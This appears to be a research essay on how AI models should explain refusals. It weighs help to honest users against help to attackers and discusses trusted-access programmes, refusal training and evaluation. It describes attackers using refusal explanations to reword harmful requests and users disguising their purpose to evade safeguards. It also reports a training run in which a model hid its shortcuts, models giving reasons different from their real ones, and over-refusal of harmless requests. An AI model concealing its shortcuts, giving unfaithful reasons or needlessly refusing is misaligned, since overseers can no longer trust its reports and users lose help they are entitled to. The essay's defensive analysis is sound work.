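The safer message identifies which part of the task can go ahead without revealing how the system detected the problem, and this form should also transfer. The assistant does much the same when it tells the network administrator that the scan is fine and the password test isn't.

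The administrator's employer could also list its approved maintenance jobs in a system that the assistant can read but nobody can edit from the chat. The assistant could then tell her, "The approved job covers scanning the office network, not testing passwords." She would know to ask her manager to extend the job. An intruder who had taken over her chat session would learn what the job covered, but he couldn't extend it by claiming to have permission.

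## How much should a model say in a given case?

A refusal message goes to everyone who sends a similar request, so a developer has to choose it for a group that may include both network administrators and intruders. One way to choose is to weigh what a reason does for the honest members of the group against what it does for the attackers. The reason is worth giving if

*h* × *g* × *V* > *a* × *s* × *L*

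The left side is the expected gain to honest users from each refusal, and the right side is the expected loss from attackers.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *h* | The share of refused users who are honest and have a legitimate task |
| *g* | How much the reason raises their chance of finishing it |
| *V* | The value of one finished task |
| *a* | The share of refused users who are adaptive attackers |
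| *s* | How much the reason raises their chance of success |
| *L* | The average loss from one successful attack |

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of refused users are honest and that giving a reason raises their completion rate by 25 percentage points. The gain is 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225 finished tasks per refusal. Suppose also that 1% are adaptive attackers and that the reason raises their success rate by 9 percentage points, the increase Man and colleagues measured for hand-written explanations. That adds 0.01 × 0.09, or 0.0009 successful attacks per refusal. The result is 250 extra finished tasks for each extra successful attack, so giving the reason is worthwhile unless one successful attack does more harm than 250 finished tasks do good. If 10% of refused users are adaptive attackers, the threshold falls to 25 tasks.

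The loss has to be an average over all successful attacks, and rare disasters can dominate it. If 99 attacks in 100 each cancel out the value of ten finished tasks and the other cancels out the value of a million, the average loss is about 10,000 tasks. A developer who considered only a typical attack would wrongly choose to explain the refusal.

Man and colleagues use a stricter test, calling a message safe only if it helps the honest task without increasing the attacker's chance of success at all. That is a good target for training, but it would rule out a reason that helped a thousand honest tasks succeed if it also led to one more minor harm, such as a rude poem.

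### What moves the answer

Changing one fact at a time in the example shows how sensitive the result is:

| Change | Break-even cost of an attack, in finished tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| 10% of refused users are adaptive attackers | 25 |
| Identity checks reduce attackers to 0.1% | 2,500 |
| The reason names something hard to fake, so it raises attack success by only 1 point | 2,250 |
| The reason raises honest completion by only 1.5 points, as hand-written explanations did for Man and colleagues | 15 |

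The third and fourth changes are the easiest for a developer to make, by verifying users and by relying on substantive criteria instead of proxies. The last row shows how important it is to write a reason that users can act on.

Allowing repeated attempts can reduce the added harm from giving a reason, because only the *increase* in attack success counts. An attacker who would succeed 95% of the time anyway can gain at most 5 percentage points from a reason. If the developer limits him to a few attempts, he succeeds less often overall, but each hint helps him more because he can no longer find the answer by trial and error. A developer who adds a limit should redo the comparison and not assume that explanations have become safer.

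Giving a reason also does little harm if attackers already know what it reveals. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a defence that checks an agent's requests against a list of permitted purposes. In its tests, AI attackers received different amounts of information about the defence. The exact list helped them most, while knowing which model ran the guardrail didn't help once they knew that a guardrail existed. Even with the list, the most capable attacker failed more than 85% of the time. The attacking models often refused to write attacks, so a willing human might do better. Still, the results suggest that the exact wording of a boundary deserves more protection than general facts about how the system works.

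Better filters can weaken the case for explaining. The invented filter from the discussion of hidden refusals flagged 999 honest requests and 95 harmful ones. With the same 25-point and 9-point effects, and assuming that everyone who sends a harmful request adapts, the break-even point is about 29 tasks. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, its newer biology filters flag harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than the ones it launched with Fable 5. If the invented filter improved by as much and still caught the 95 harmful requests, it would flag only 150 honest ones, and the break-even point would drop to about 4. Far fewer honest people would need an explanation, and attackers would make up a much larger share of the people who received one.

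### One part at a time

A reason isn't all or nothing, so a developer should apply the comparison separately to each part of the message. Suppose the 25-point gain and the 9-point cost in the example divide up as follows for the administrator's password test. The numbers are again invented:

| Part of the message | Gain for honest users | Gain for attackers | Break-even cost of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
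| The part refused | 15 points | 1 point | 1,350 tasks |
| The ground | 2 points | 0.5 points | 360 tasks |
| The trigger | 3 points | 7 points | 39 tasks |
| A way forward | 5 points | 0.5 points | 900 tasks |

To use the table, the developer needs a rough cost for an attack. Suppose a finished task is worth $50, and one successful attacker in 20 uses the script for a break-in he couldn't otherwise have managed, which costs the victim $100,000. The average loss per successful attacker is then $5,000, or the value of 100 finished tasks.

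At that value, the full explanation passes because 100 is below its threshold of 250, but the trigger fails when judged separately because its threshold is only 39. Leaving out the trigger raises the net benefit from 0.135 to 0.178 tasks per refusal. A developer who compared only a full explanation with a bare refusal would have missed the best message, which is the explanation without the trigger.

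The parts also overlap. Once the administrator knows that the password test is the problem, she can probably guess the ground, so stating it does little to help her finish. It may still be worth stating for other reasons, such as letting her dispute the decision.

The table doesn't include the fact of refusal because hiding a refusal does a different kind of harm by leaving the user with a false belief. For ordinary requests for help, the developer should always disclose the refusal and use the comparison only to decide what to add.

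### Four cases

The same comparison recommends quite different messages for different requests. All four of these would state openly that the system is declining:

| Part | When to take two medicines | Testing default passwords | Growing a dangerous virus | An operator's confidential instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The part refused | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The ground | Yes | Yes | Only a published category | Only that the assistant can't discuss its instructions |
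| The trigger | Yes, if the system knows it | No | No | No |
| A way forward | Yes | Yes | Yes, for researchers who can prove who they are | Yes |

A woman caring for her father asks how many hours apart he should take two of his medicines, and a biology filter blocks the question. This kind of mistake was likely with Fable 5, which Anthropic deliberately launched with almost all biology queries blocked. An attacker gains almost nothing from an explanation, since a pharmacist or the leaflet in the box would answer the question, but the woman could seriously harm her father if she guesses. The system should tell her that an automatic check blocked her question, that such checks sometimes block ordinary health questions, and that a pharmacist can help.

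The answer changes if someone asks how much of a medicine would be fatal. The person asking may be the one at risk, and telling them what prompted the refusal would show them what to leave out next time. The model should say which information it won't give and offer a crisis line, without suggesting wording that would have gotten an answer.

**A dual-use security question.** The model should tell the administrator that the scan is fine and the password test isn't. An intruder can act on this only by dropping the password test. A sample refusal in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also names the part refused. When a user asks for a tool that gets around the password store on a Mac, the model begins, "I can't provide code that bypasses macOS Keychain prompts". If the model instead revealed what triggered the refusal, such as the number of devices in the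 administrator's script, an intruder would learn how to make the same harmful script look more modest.

**A request near biological weapons.** Suppose a vaccine researcher asks for help growing a dangerous virus. Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a weapons programme and a vaccine laboratory may ask the same question. Suppose also that the average loss from a successful attack equals ten million finished tasks, after allowing for how rarely such an attack would lead to a weapon. The 15-point benefit to honest users would then justify naming the refused part only if doing so raised an attacker's chance of success by less than about 1.4 in a million, an effect too small for any developer to measure.

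The attackers here may also be patient. According to the Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic found that some users had hidden their location and disguised the purpose of their work to avoid its safeguards. People like this would study a refusal closely.

The developer can still disclose what is already public. Anthropic's announcement lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the areas that Fable 5 hands to a less capable model, so naming virology in a message to the user reveals very little. The message can also mention a programme for verified researchers. This gives slightly more information than the bare refusal OpenAI prefers for a similar question, and it could save the vaccine researcher days of fruitless rewording.

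**An operator's confidential instructions.** A customer asks a shop's assistant what its instructions say about refunds. He probably just wants a refund, so quoting the instructions would do him little good, but it would give a dishonest customer what he was looking for. If the shop allows it, the assistant can instead say that shop staff approve refunds, as in OpenAI's refund example.

The customer's interest is stronger if the instructions work against him, for instance by telling the assistant not to mention a safety recall. His safety is then at stake, and the shop's wish for secrecy shouldn't outweigh it. OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind its models' behavior in its own consumer products. It encourages companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it.

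### Simpler rules

Estimating six quantities for every kind of request is a lot of work, and the estimates will often be poor. A developer might reasonably prefer a simple rule, even if it gives the wrong answer in some cases.

If a company's rule is to always explain refusals, outsiders can check whether it complies. Anyone who receives a bare refusal knows that the company has broken the rule, and the company can't cite security whenever an explanation would be embarrassing. The model also doesn't have to guess which users are dangerous. And since attackers can often find a filter's weak points by trial and error, withholding explanations may protect less than it seems to. But the rule fails badly when one successful attack could be catastrophic. It also forces a system to make up an explanation when it can't identify why it refused.

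There is a reasonable case for never explaining refusals. A fixed message can't reveal a protected detail or give a false reason, and an attacker can't argue with it. According to Man and colleagues, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial filter, works roughly this way, returning a fixed message written by the company using it. In their experiment, hand-written explanations helped honest users so little that giving no explanation was probably the better choice.

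Good explanations change that result. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, learned messages helped honest users a great deal without measurably reducing security. A rule against explaining would have denied users that help.

With one fixed message per category, the company can have lawyers, security staff and translators review every sentence in advance. The message can't leak details of a particular request, and everyone who asks about the same subject gets the same reply. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a defender who was studying a worm that stole passwords from Claude Code users. When he asked Claude Code how the worm worked, his request was blocked with a message of this kind, which linked to Anthropic's usage policy and its programme for security professionals. The links gave him a way forward, but he couldn't learn from the message which part of his question had triggered the block.

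This is probably the best default for a separate filter, which usually identifies only the category. A model that has read the whole conversation can do better by also saying which part of the request it refused, at least when the harm from a mistake is limited.

### Saying less to suspicious users

Instead of giving everyone the same message, a system could explain less as its suspicion of a user grows. This follows directly from the comparison. If a particular user has probability *p* of being an attacker and is otherwise honest, a reason is worth giving as long as *p* is below

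*gV* ÷ (*gV* + *sL*)

A user with a long record of harmless requests would get a full explanation of a refusal, while one who had just sent 50 versions of a refused request would get a single sentence. This would preserve most of the benefit of explanations for honest users while denying most of it to attackers.

The problem is that even slight suspicion can deny honest users a full explanation. In the administrator's case, where an attack counts as a loss equal to 100 finished tasks, the cut-off for a full explanation is 2.7%. A group in which 3% of users are attackers would therefore lose it, although the other 97% are honest. Leaving out the trigger for everyone raises the cut-off to about 10%. This spares many more people, but most of those the system treats as suspects could still be innocent.

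They wouldn't be a random selection either. Helton compares Anthropic's cybersecurity checks to a bank's customer checks, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever departs from it. Someone whose job is to test networks departs from normal activity every day. The competition data suggest that even an honest statement of authorization can count against a user. A careful attacker of the kind Anthropic described tries to look ordinary, and might receive the better explanation.

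Shortening a refusal when a user looks suspicious can also reveal the suspicion. An intruder can send the same request from two accounts and compare the replies. If one is shorter, he knows which account the company is watching and can abandon it before the company learns more about him. An honest user who compares replies with a colleague learns that the company suspects her, but not why.

The developer could hide this by giving some ordinary users short messages at random, but many of them would then get no reasons. Suppose the system suspects 2% of users. For only about 10% of short messages to go to suspected users, it would also have to withhold reasons from 18% of everyone else.

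It would be fairer for a model to base its refusal message on the request, and to make an exception only when there is strong evidence of bulk probing. EU law similarly exempts bulk spam from the duty to give reasons. Revealing suspicion to someone who is probing in bulk does less harm, because the company will probably close their account soon. A company can also safely tell people more once it has checked who they are.

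### Trusted access for verified professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes that give vetted people fewer refusals. The idea isn't new. By May 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its filters after checking them by hand. The programmes have since grown and split into tiers:

| Programme | Who can apply | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Defensive security work on some general models |
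| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized attack testing, including with specialized models |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis and checking for vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access and Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attack testing, and in the highest tier tests of critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Organizations | Life-sciences research |
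| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-sciences professionals | Biology research with looser safeguards |

Demand seems considerable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security workers have had high rates of refusal from the leading models. By September 2026, thousands of them were using Daybreak across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). In the life sciences, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) limits access to organizations that do research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, describes a related scheme for outside developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness.

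Verifying users lowers the share of attackers and makes each attempt riskier, because an attacker who gets caught loses an account that was hard to obtain. It can also help honest users far more than an explanation can, because approval can remove the refusal altogether, while a good explanation helps someone find a permitted version of her task.

OpenAI tested two models on a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. No wording of a refusal could produce a gain of more than 90 points. The requests were chosen to be sensitive, though, so the 1.5% figure doesn't describe everyday security work.

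Approval for the lower tier barely helped with these requests. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refused, and the completion rate rose only to 2.0%. In the Mac example, the reply to a Blue user began almost exactly like the reply to a member of the public. From that opening, an approved defender couldn't tell whether her approval had failed to take effect or didn't cover the task.

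A refusal to an approved user should answer that question. According to OpenAI, approval alone doesn't turn on the looser safeguards, and in its coding app the user has to switch them on before making a request. Blue approval also leaves the standard safeguards in place on some of the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. "Daybreak is off for this request" or "This task needs Daybreak Red" would save the administrator confusion without helping an intruder who lacks approval.

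Verified access also makes a stolen account more dangerous, because the account comes with weaker safeguards. OpenAI therefore requires individuals in Daybreak to use a physical security key. Anthropic retains data from most participants to look for misuse. From December 15, 2026, it will also require phishing-resistant sign-in methods, even in its lowest tier. Some things remain forbidden in every tier, such as extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. The model should tell a verified user which of these limits a request has hit, since the list is public.

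### When the programme itself says no

These programmes can create a new unexplained refusal. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote on OpenAI's forum that he had passed its identity check and then repeatedly received a message that either his identity "couldn't be verified" or his account was "ineligible", two problems with different remedies. He added that Anthropic had approved him immediately and that OpenAI's support staff told him they couldn't escalate the case.

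One person's account doesn't show how common this is, but such systems do make mistakes. OpenAI has acknowledged a technical fault in its verification process. Because of it, the company withdrew access from some individual Daybreak Blue users and asked them to apply again. That fault may not have affected the researcher.

Anthropic is somewhat more open. In October 2026, it published five general reasons why an organization might not qualify, including the nature of its work, whether Anthropic can confirm who it is, and whether its main customers are military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but she can't tell from the list which problem to fix.

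The comparison favours a more specific reason here than in a chat. Most applicants have already identified themselves, and someone who can apply only once a week gets about 52 attempts a year rather than thousands. Evidence for many of the criteria is also hard to fake. Anthropic asks applicants for evidence it can check, such as an entry in a public registry. If Anthropic told a testing firm that it couldn't find the firm's accreditation, an honest firm could send the right link, while an impostor would have to get into the registry. A company has better grounds for silence when it suspects that an applicant is a front for someone else, because a precise reason would show the applicant which part of the cover story had failed.

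Trusted access can't replace explanations for people who don't have it. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme isn't open to people on its free plan, Daybreak isn't available in every region, and few people will go through an identity check to ask a single question. Even the fastest route takes time. Anthropic's target is two days for its lowest tier and two weeks for the next. An administrator who finds an intruder on her network needs to know right away which part of her request the assistant will help with.

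A refusal is a good place to mention the programme to users who could qualify. Through Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form, anyone who thinks a cybersecurity block was mistaken can apply for an adjustment. Linking to such a form gives honest professionals a remedy at almost no risk, because an attacker who follows the link still has to prove that he is a legitimate professional.

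## How can a model be trained and tested to explain refusals well?

A model learns how to refuse from example replies and from the scores that people or other models give its own replies. Early scoring pushed models towards saying very little.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an earlier Anthropic assistant that often refused controversial questions and, after one objectionable request, could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The crowdworkers who rated its replies had rewarded evasiveness when a request was harmful. Anthropic wanted a new assistant that was never evasive and always explained its refusals, and it replaced human ratings of harmlessness with feedback from an AI model. Avoiding evasiveness also mattered because Anthropic wanted to train later models against large numbers of automated attacks, and a model trained that hard on harmlessness might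 otherwise learn simply to refuse.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) made the scoring more detailed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as splitting a policy into clauses so that a model gets feedback on each one. A refusal that rightly declines but scolds the user could then pass one clause and fail another.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

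Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training is brittle because it teaches a model to judge the user's intent. OpenAI's o3, which answered the fireworks question in full, refused a version that asked for the same details in slightly more suspicious words. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, concentrates on whether the answer is safe. It works like this:

1. OpenAI writes a specification for each category of sensitive request, setting out what makes an answer safe or unsafe.
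2. A reasoning model receives a request together with the specification, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. It can answer in full, give only general guidance, or decline with a brief reason and some alternatives.
3. Another model discards the unsafe answers.
4. The model in training learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone, without the specification.
5. It then writes new answers of its own, and two reward models, which are models that grade replies, score each answer from 0 to 1. One grades safety (*s*) and the other helpfulness (*h*).

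The reward for an answer is

*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked. It can also earn one indirectly, by offering relevant alternatives and a "transparent, well-reasoned" refusal. Here are some invented scores for the network administrator's request:

| Reply | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole script, with a working password test | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
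| The scan, with the password test in outline | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "I can't help with this." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The scan, with a reason for leaving out the password test | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

OpenAI multiplies the scores, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for a clearly unsafe answer. If it added them, the whole script would get 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so a model would lose only 0.1 by breaking the rules.

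To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and compared them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, the safe-completion model gave safe answers more often, and those answers were slightly more helpful. GPT-5 Thinking was safe on dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3, although those two models also differ in many ways besides their safety training. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On biology prompts, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

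Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the comparison model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The largest gain in helpfulness, more than a full point on a four-point scale, came on malicious prompts. This is partly due to how the scale is defined. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2, and a concrete alternative scores 3. A model can gain a point by replacing "I can't help with this" with a few sentences of safety advice, even if the user doesn't want it. Giving a true reason for the refusal doesn't raise the score by itself.

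### What the reward leaves out

Both reward models score only the prompt and the final answer, so their scores can't reflect what an attacker does next. Suppose the assistant explains in its refusal that the script would try passwords on every device it finds, not on a list the administrator supplies. The explanation makes the reply more helpful, so *h* rises from 0.7 to 0.8. It contains nothing dangerous, so *s* stays at 1, and training favours telling the user what triggered the refusal. An intruder can then come back with a list of someone else's devices. If the assistant writes the script this time, the new answer scores 0, but the refusal that gave the intruder the hint still scores 0.8.

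A developer could correct this by charging each message for the help it gives attackers:

*r* = *h* × *s* − *c* × Δ

Here Δ is how much the message raises an attacker's chance of success over the next few attempts, and *c* is the weight the developer puts on that. If naming the trigger adds 0.1 to helpfulness and 7 percentage points to attack success, the model should leave it out whenever *c* is above about 1.4. This formula is a suggestion, and using it takes a lot of resources because the developer has to run an attacker during training, as Man and colleagues did, to estimate Δ.

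The reward models also can't distinguish a true reason from a plausible one. In one of OpenAI's training examples, the reason the model gives differs from the one it used to decide. A user asks about paying for gum and walking out with earbuds. In its written reasoning, the model matches the request to a forbidden category in the policy, then plans to say that stealing is wrong. The reply cites ethics and the law but never mentions the policy. Neither reason is false, since the policy exists because stealing is wrong. But training on such examples teaches a model to decide for one reason and give another, which may be part of why the models that Li and colleagues tested gave mostly ethical reasons.

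### Training on reasons alone

A typical training example for refusals opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what each part teaches. They took 256 harmful requests with refusals and prepared versions of the replies that contained only the stock phrase, only the reason, or both. They then trained small open models on each version, mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions, and tested them on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound harmful. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

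| What the training refusals contained | Harmful requests answered, in two test sets | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and reason | 2% and 2% | 40% |
| Stock phrase only | 3% and 2% | 46% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 65% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 4% and 5% | 75% |

The model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on reasons alone explained how and still declined to help blow up a house.

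Safety seems to drop slightly. On one of the two test sets, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 2% to 6%, and for another model, Mistral-7B, it rose from 0% to 6%, though Kim and Kim call safety comparable. On four collections of requests that included disguised ones, training on reasons alone did about as well as training on both parts, with average failure rates of 20% and 21% for Llama, while training on the stock phrase alone did worst, at 25%.

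The damage seems to come from repetition. When every harmful request in training gets a reply with the same opening words, a model can learn to associate those words with surface features of the request. Kim and Kim tested this by adding the stock phrase only to refusals of requests containing a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share barely changed for questions about killing, stealing and drugs. Even starting every training reply with a friendly "Thank you for asking!" before the reason cut the share of harmless requests answered from 65% to 45%.

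This is a problem for anyone who wants refusals to be open. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on reasons alone replied that this is illegal and dangerous, but never said that it was declining. A reader can easily infer that refusal. But if the assistant explained the risks of password testing and supplied the scan without mentioning that it had left out the test, the refusal would be harder to notice and close to hidden.

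Two of Kim and Kim's other results suggest a compromise. Moving the stock phrase to the end of the reply raised the share of harmless requests answered from 40% to 56%, and using 15 different wordings at the start raised it to 55%. A developer could try both, so that the model gives its reason and then says plainly, in varied wording, what it won't do. The main results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Kim and Kim didn't test whether the reasons were faithful or whether attackers could use them.

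Work on other kinds of misbehavior also suggests that training a model on reasons can improve its behavior more than training it on examples of correct conduct. Anthropic reported in 2026 that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas greatly reduced the models' own misbehavior on a very different test. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

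### When only the explanation improves

Training a model on good reasons is different from rewarding it for reasons that sound good, because a model can earn that reward by changing only what it writes. Google has published an example of something similar.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggested a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the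 start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the silent ones rose from 11 to about 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought it was going well.

The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. But in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is a likely cause of the drop.

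Google's example isn't about refusals, so applying it to them is an inference. Suppose a model habitually refuses messages containing the word "payload", as a keyword filter would, and says so. Graders mark this reason down because it sounds arbitrary, and reward replies that talk about protecting the owners of devices. Training can most easily raise the score by changing the stated reason without changing the habit. The model then refuses just as many honest administrators, and the developer loses the clue that would have exposed the problem.

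Rewarding careful reasons could also make some of a reasoning model's decisions more careful, because its written reasoning affects what it decides. But ratings of the explanation can't show whether the decisions became more careful or only the explanations did.

OpenAI's reward has the advantage of grading only the final answer, which puts no direct pressure on the reasoning. A developer can therefore compare the model's reasoning with the reason it gave the user. This comparison is imperfect because the earlier stage of safe-completion training teaches the model to cite the policy in its reasoning, and it may do so even when something else led it to refuse.

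### A proposed evaluation

Existing tests each cover part of the problem. Kim and Kim measured false refusals, Zheng and colleagues measured how people felt, and Man and colleagues measured what attackers gained. The evaluation proposed here would measure all three on the same refusals.

The tester starts with matched pairs of requests, similar to the task pairs Man and colleagues used in training. In one pair, the administrator wants to test passwords on her own network and an intruder wants to test them on someone else's. Both need the same tools and word their requests in nearly the same way.

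The tester next records the system's decision on each request and attaches different messages to it:

| Version | What the person refused reads |
|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing, or an error code |
| Bare | "I can't help with this request as it stands." |
| Explained | The part refused, the ground and a way forward |

Because the decision stays the same, any difference between the versions must come from the message. Honest users and attackers get the same number of further attempts. The attacker should be able to read every message, keep notes from one task to the next, and differ from any attacker used in training. It also helps to run the explained version again with an attacker who sees only the bare message. If attacks still succeed more often than in the bare version, the explanation is probably doing harm in some way other than by informing the attacker.

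Each message gets five scores:

| Score | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Recovered tasks | How many more honest tasks succeed than after a bare refusal |
| Added attack success | How many more harmful goals succeed than after a bare refusal |
| Faithfulness | Whether the decision changes when the stated cause changes |
| User understanding | Whether people can predict which rewordings the system will accept |
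| Tone | Whether people find the message respectful or feel accused |

The tester shouldn't combine these measures into a single score, because a pleasant tone could then make up for a false reason. It would be safer to reject unfaithful messages outright, weigh recovered tasks against added attack success for the rest, and use tone only to break ties.

Added attack success is the hardest to measure precisely. Suppose attackers achieve 30 of 200 harmful goals after bare refusals and 34 of 200 after explained ones. The increase is 2 percentage points, but with so few goals, the true effect could range from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 9. A test of this size couldn't rule out an increase as large as the one Man and colleagues found for hand-written explanations. To have a good chance of detecting a real 2-point increase, the tester would need about 5,300 goals for each type of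 refusal, or somewhat fewer if both types are tested on the same goals. For requests near biological weapons, no realistic test is large enough, so the developer has to choose the message by reasoning about what each option would reveal to attackers.

### Changing the stated cause

Scoring faithfulness requires an experiment on each reason the assistant gives. If the assistant says it refused because the script would try every device it finds, the tester limits the script to a list of devices, leaves everything else the same, and sends the request again in fresh conversations. If that was the real reason, the assistant should refuse much less often.

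Models are inconsistent, and almost any rewording might change the result a little. The tester should therefore also make an edit of similar size that has nothing to do with the stated reason, and compare the two:

faithfulness = refusal rate after the unrelated edit − refusal rate after removing the stated cause

Suppose the assistant refuses 80% of the time after the unrelated edit and 20% of the time once the script has a list of devices. The score is the difference, 60 points, so the reason clearly mattered. If it refuses 80% of the time after either edit, the score is zero.

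A score of zero doesn't always mean the reason was false. A request may have two features that would each lead to a refusal, so removing one changes nothing. The tester can check for this by adding the stated cause to a similar request that the system normally accepts. If refusals rise, the cause is real but not the only one.

A vague reason can also score high. If the assistant says that the script would guess passwords, removing the guessing removes the whole problem, and almost any system would then agree to help. The experiment confirms the ground for the refusal but doesn't identify the trigger. The score for user understanding helps detect vague reasons, because people who read them will predict poorly which other versions the system would accept.

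The most informative result may be a reason that is both faithful and very useful to attackers. It means the system relies on a proxy criterion, which the explanation has exposed. The developer can drop that part of the message for now, but fixing the check is better.

### Judging what a reply delivers

All of these scores depend on deciding correctly whether a system refused. The easiest method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", but Kim and Kim's models trained on reasons alone decline without such phrases, so a search would count their refusals as compliance. It can also count compliance as refusal, because a model can say it is refusing and then supply what the user asked for. Some of the models Lee and Lee tested revealed a secret in the same sentence that declined to share it. Li and colleagues therefore classified replies by what they gave the user, and Kim and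 Kim separated real answers from overcautious ones that only seemed to comply.

Where possible, the tester should check the result directly, such as whether the script really tries the passwords. Ordinary text has to be read, and when there are thousands of attempts, another model usually reads the replies.

Automated judges agree with people fairly well on the main question. Studies usually report this with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

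κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kim and Kim report 0.81 between their judge and people. Li and colleagues got these results for theirs:

| What the judge had to decide | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model complied | 95% | 0.86 |
| The main reason given | 94% | 0.86 |
| Whether the reply presented the request as wrong | 91% | 0.79 |
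| Whether the reply actually provided alternative help | 83% | 0.61 |
| Whether it recommended a better course of action | 81% | 0.59 |
| Whether specific explanation came before the refusal | 96% | 0.55 |

The last row shows why the percentage alone can mislead. If a feature appears in only 5% of replies, two judges who each marked 5% of replies at random would still agree on about 90% of them, mostly because both left the same replies unmarked.

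The judge was worse at assessing whether a reply gave real alternative help, which is often what the administrator needs most. Testers should check whether a suggested alternative works by having people try it and seeing if they finish the task.

Even a judge with 95% accuracy can be too inaccurate for counting successful attacks. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed and the judge misclassifies 5% of successes and 5% of failures. The measured success rate will be about 6.8%, and nearly three-quarters of the counted successes will actually be failures. The error rate could also differ between versions, since a long explanation contains more text that a judge could misclassify as partial help. People should therefore read every apparent success and a random sample of the failures.
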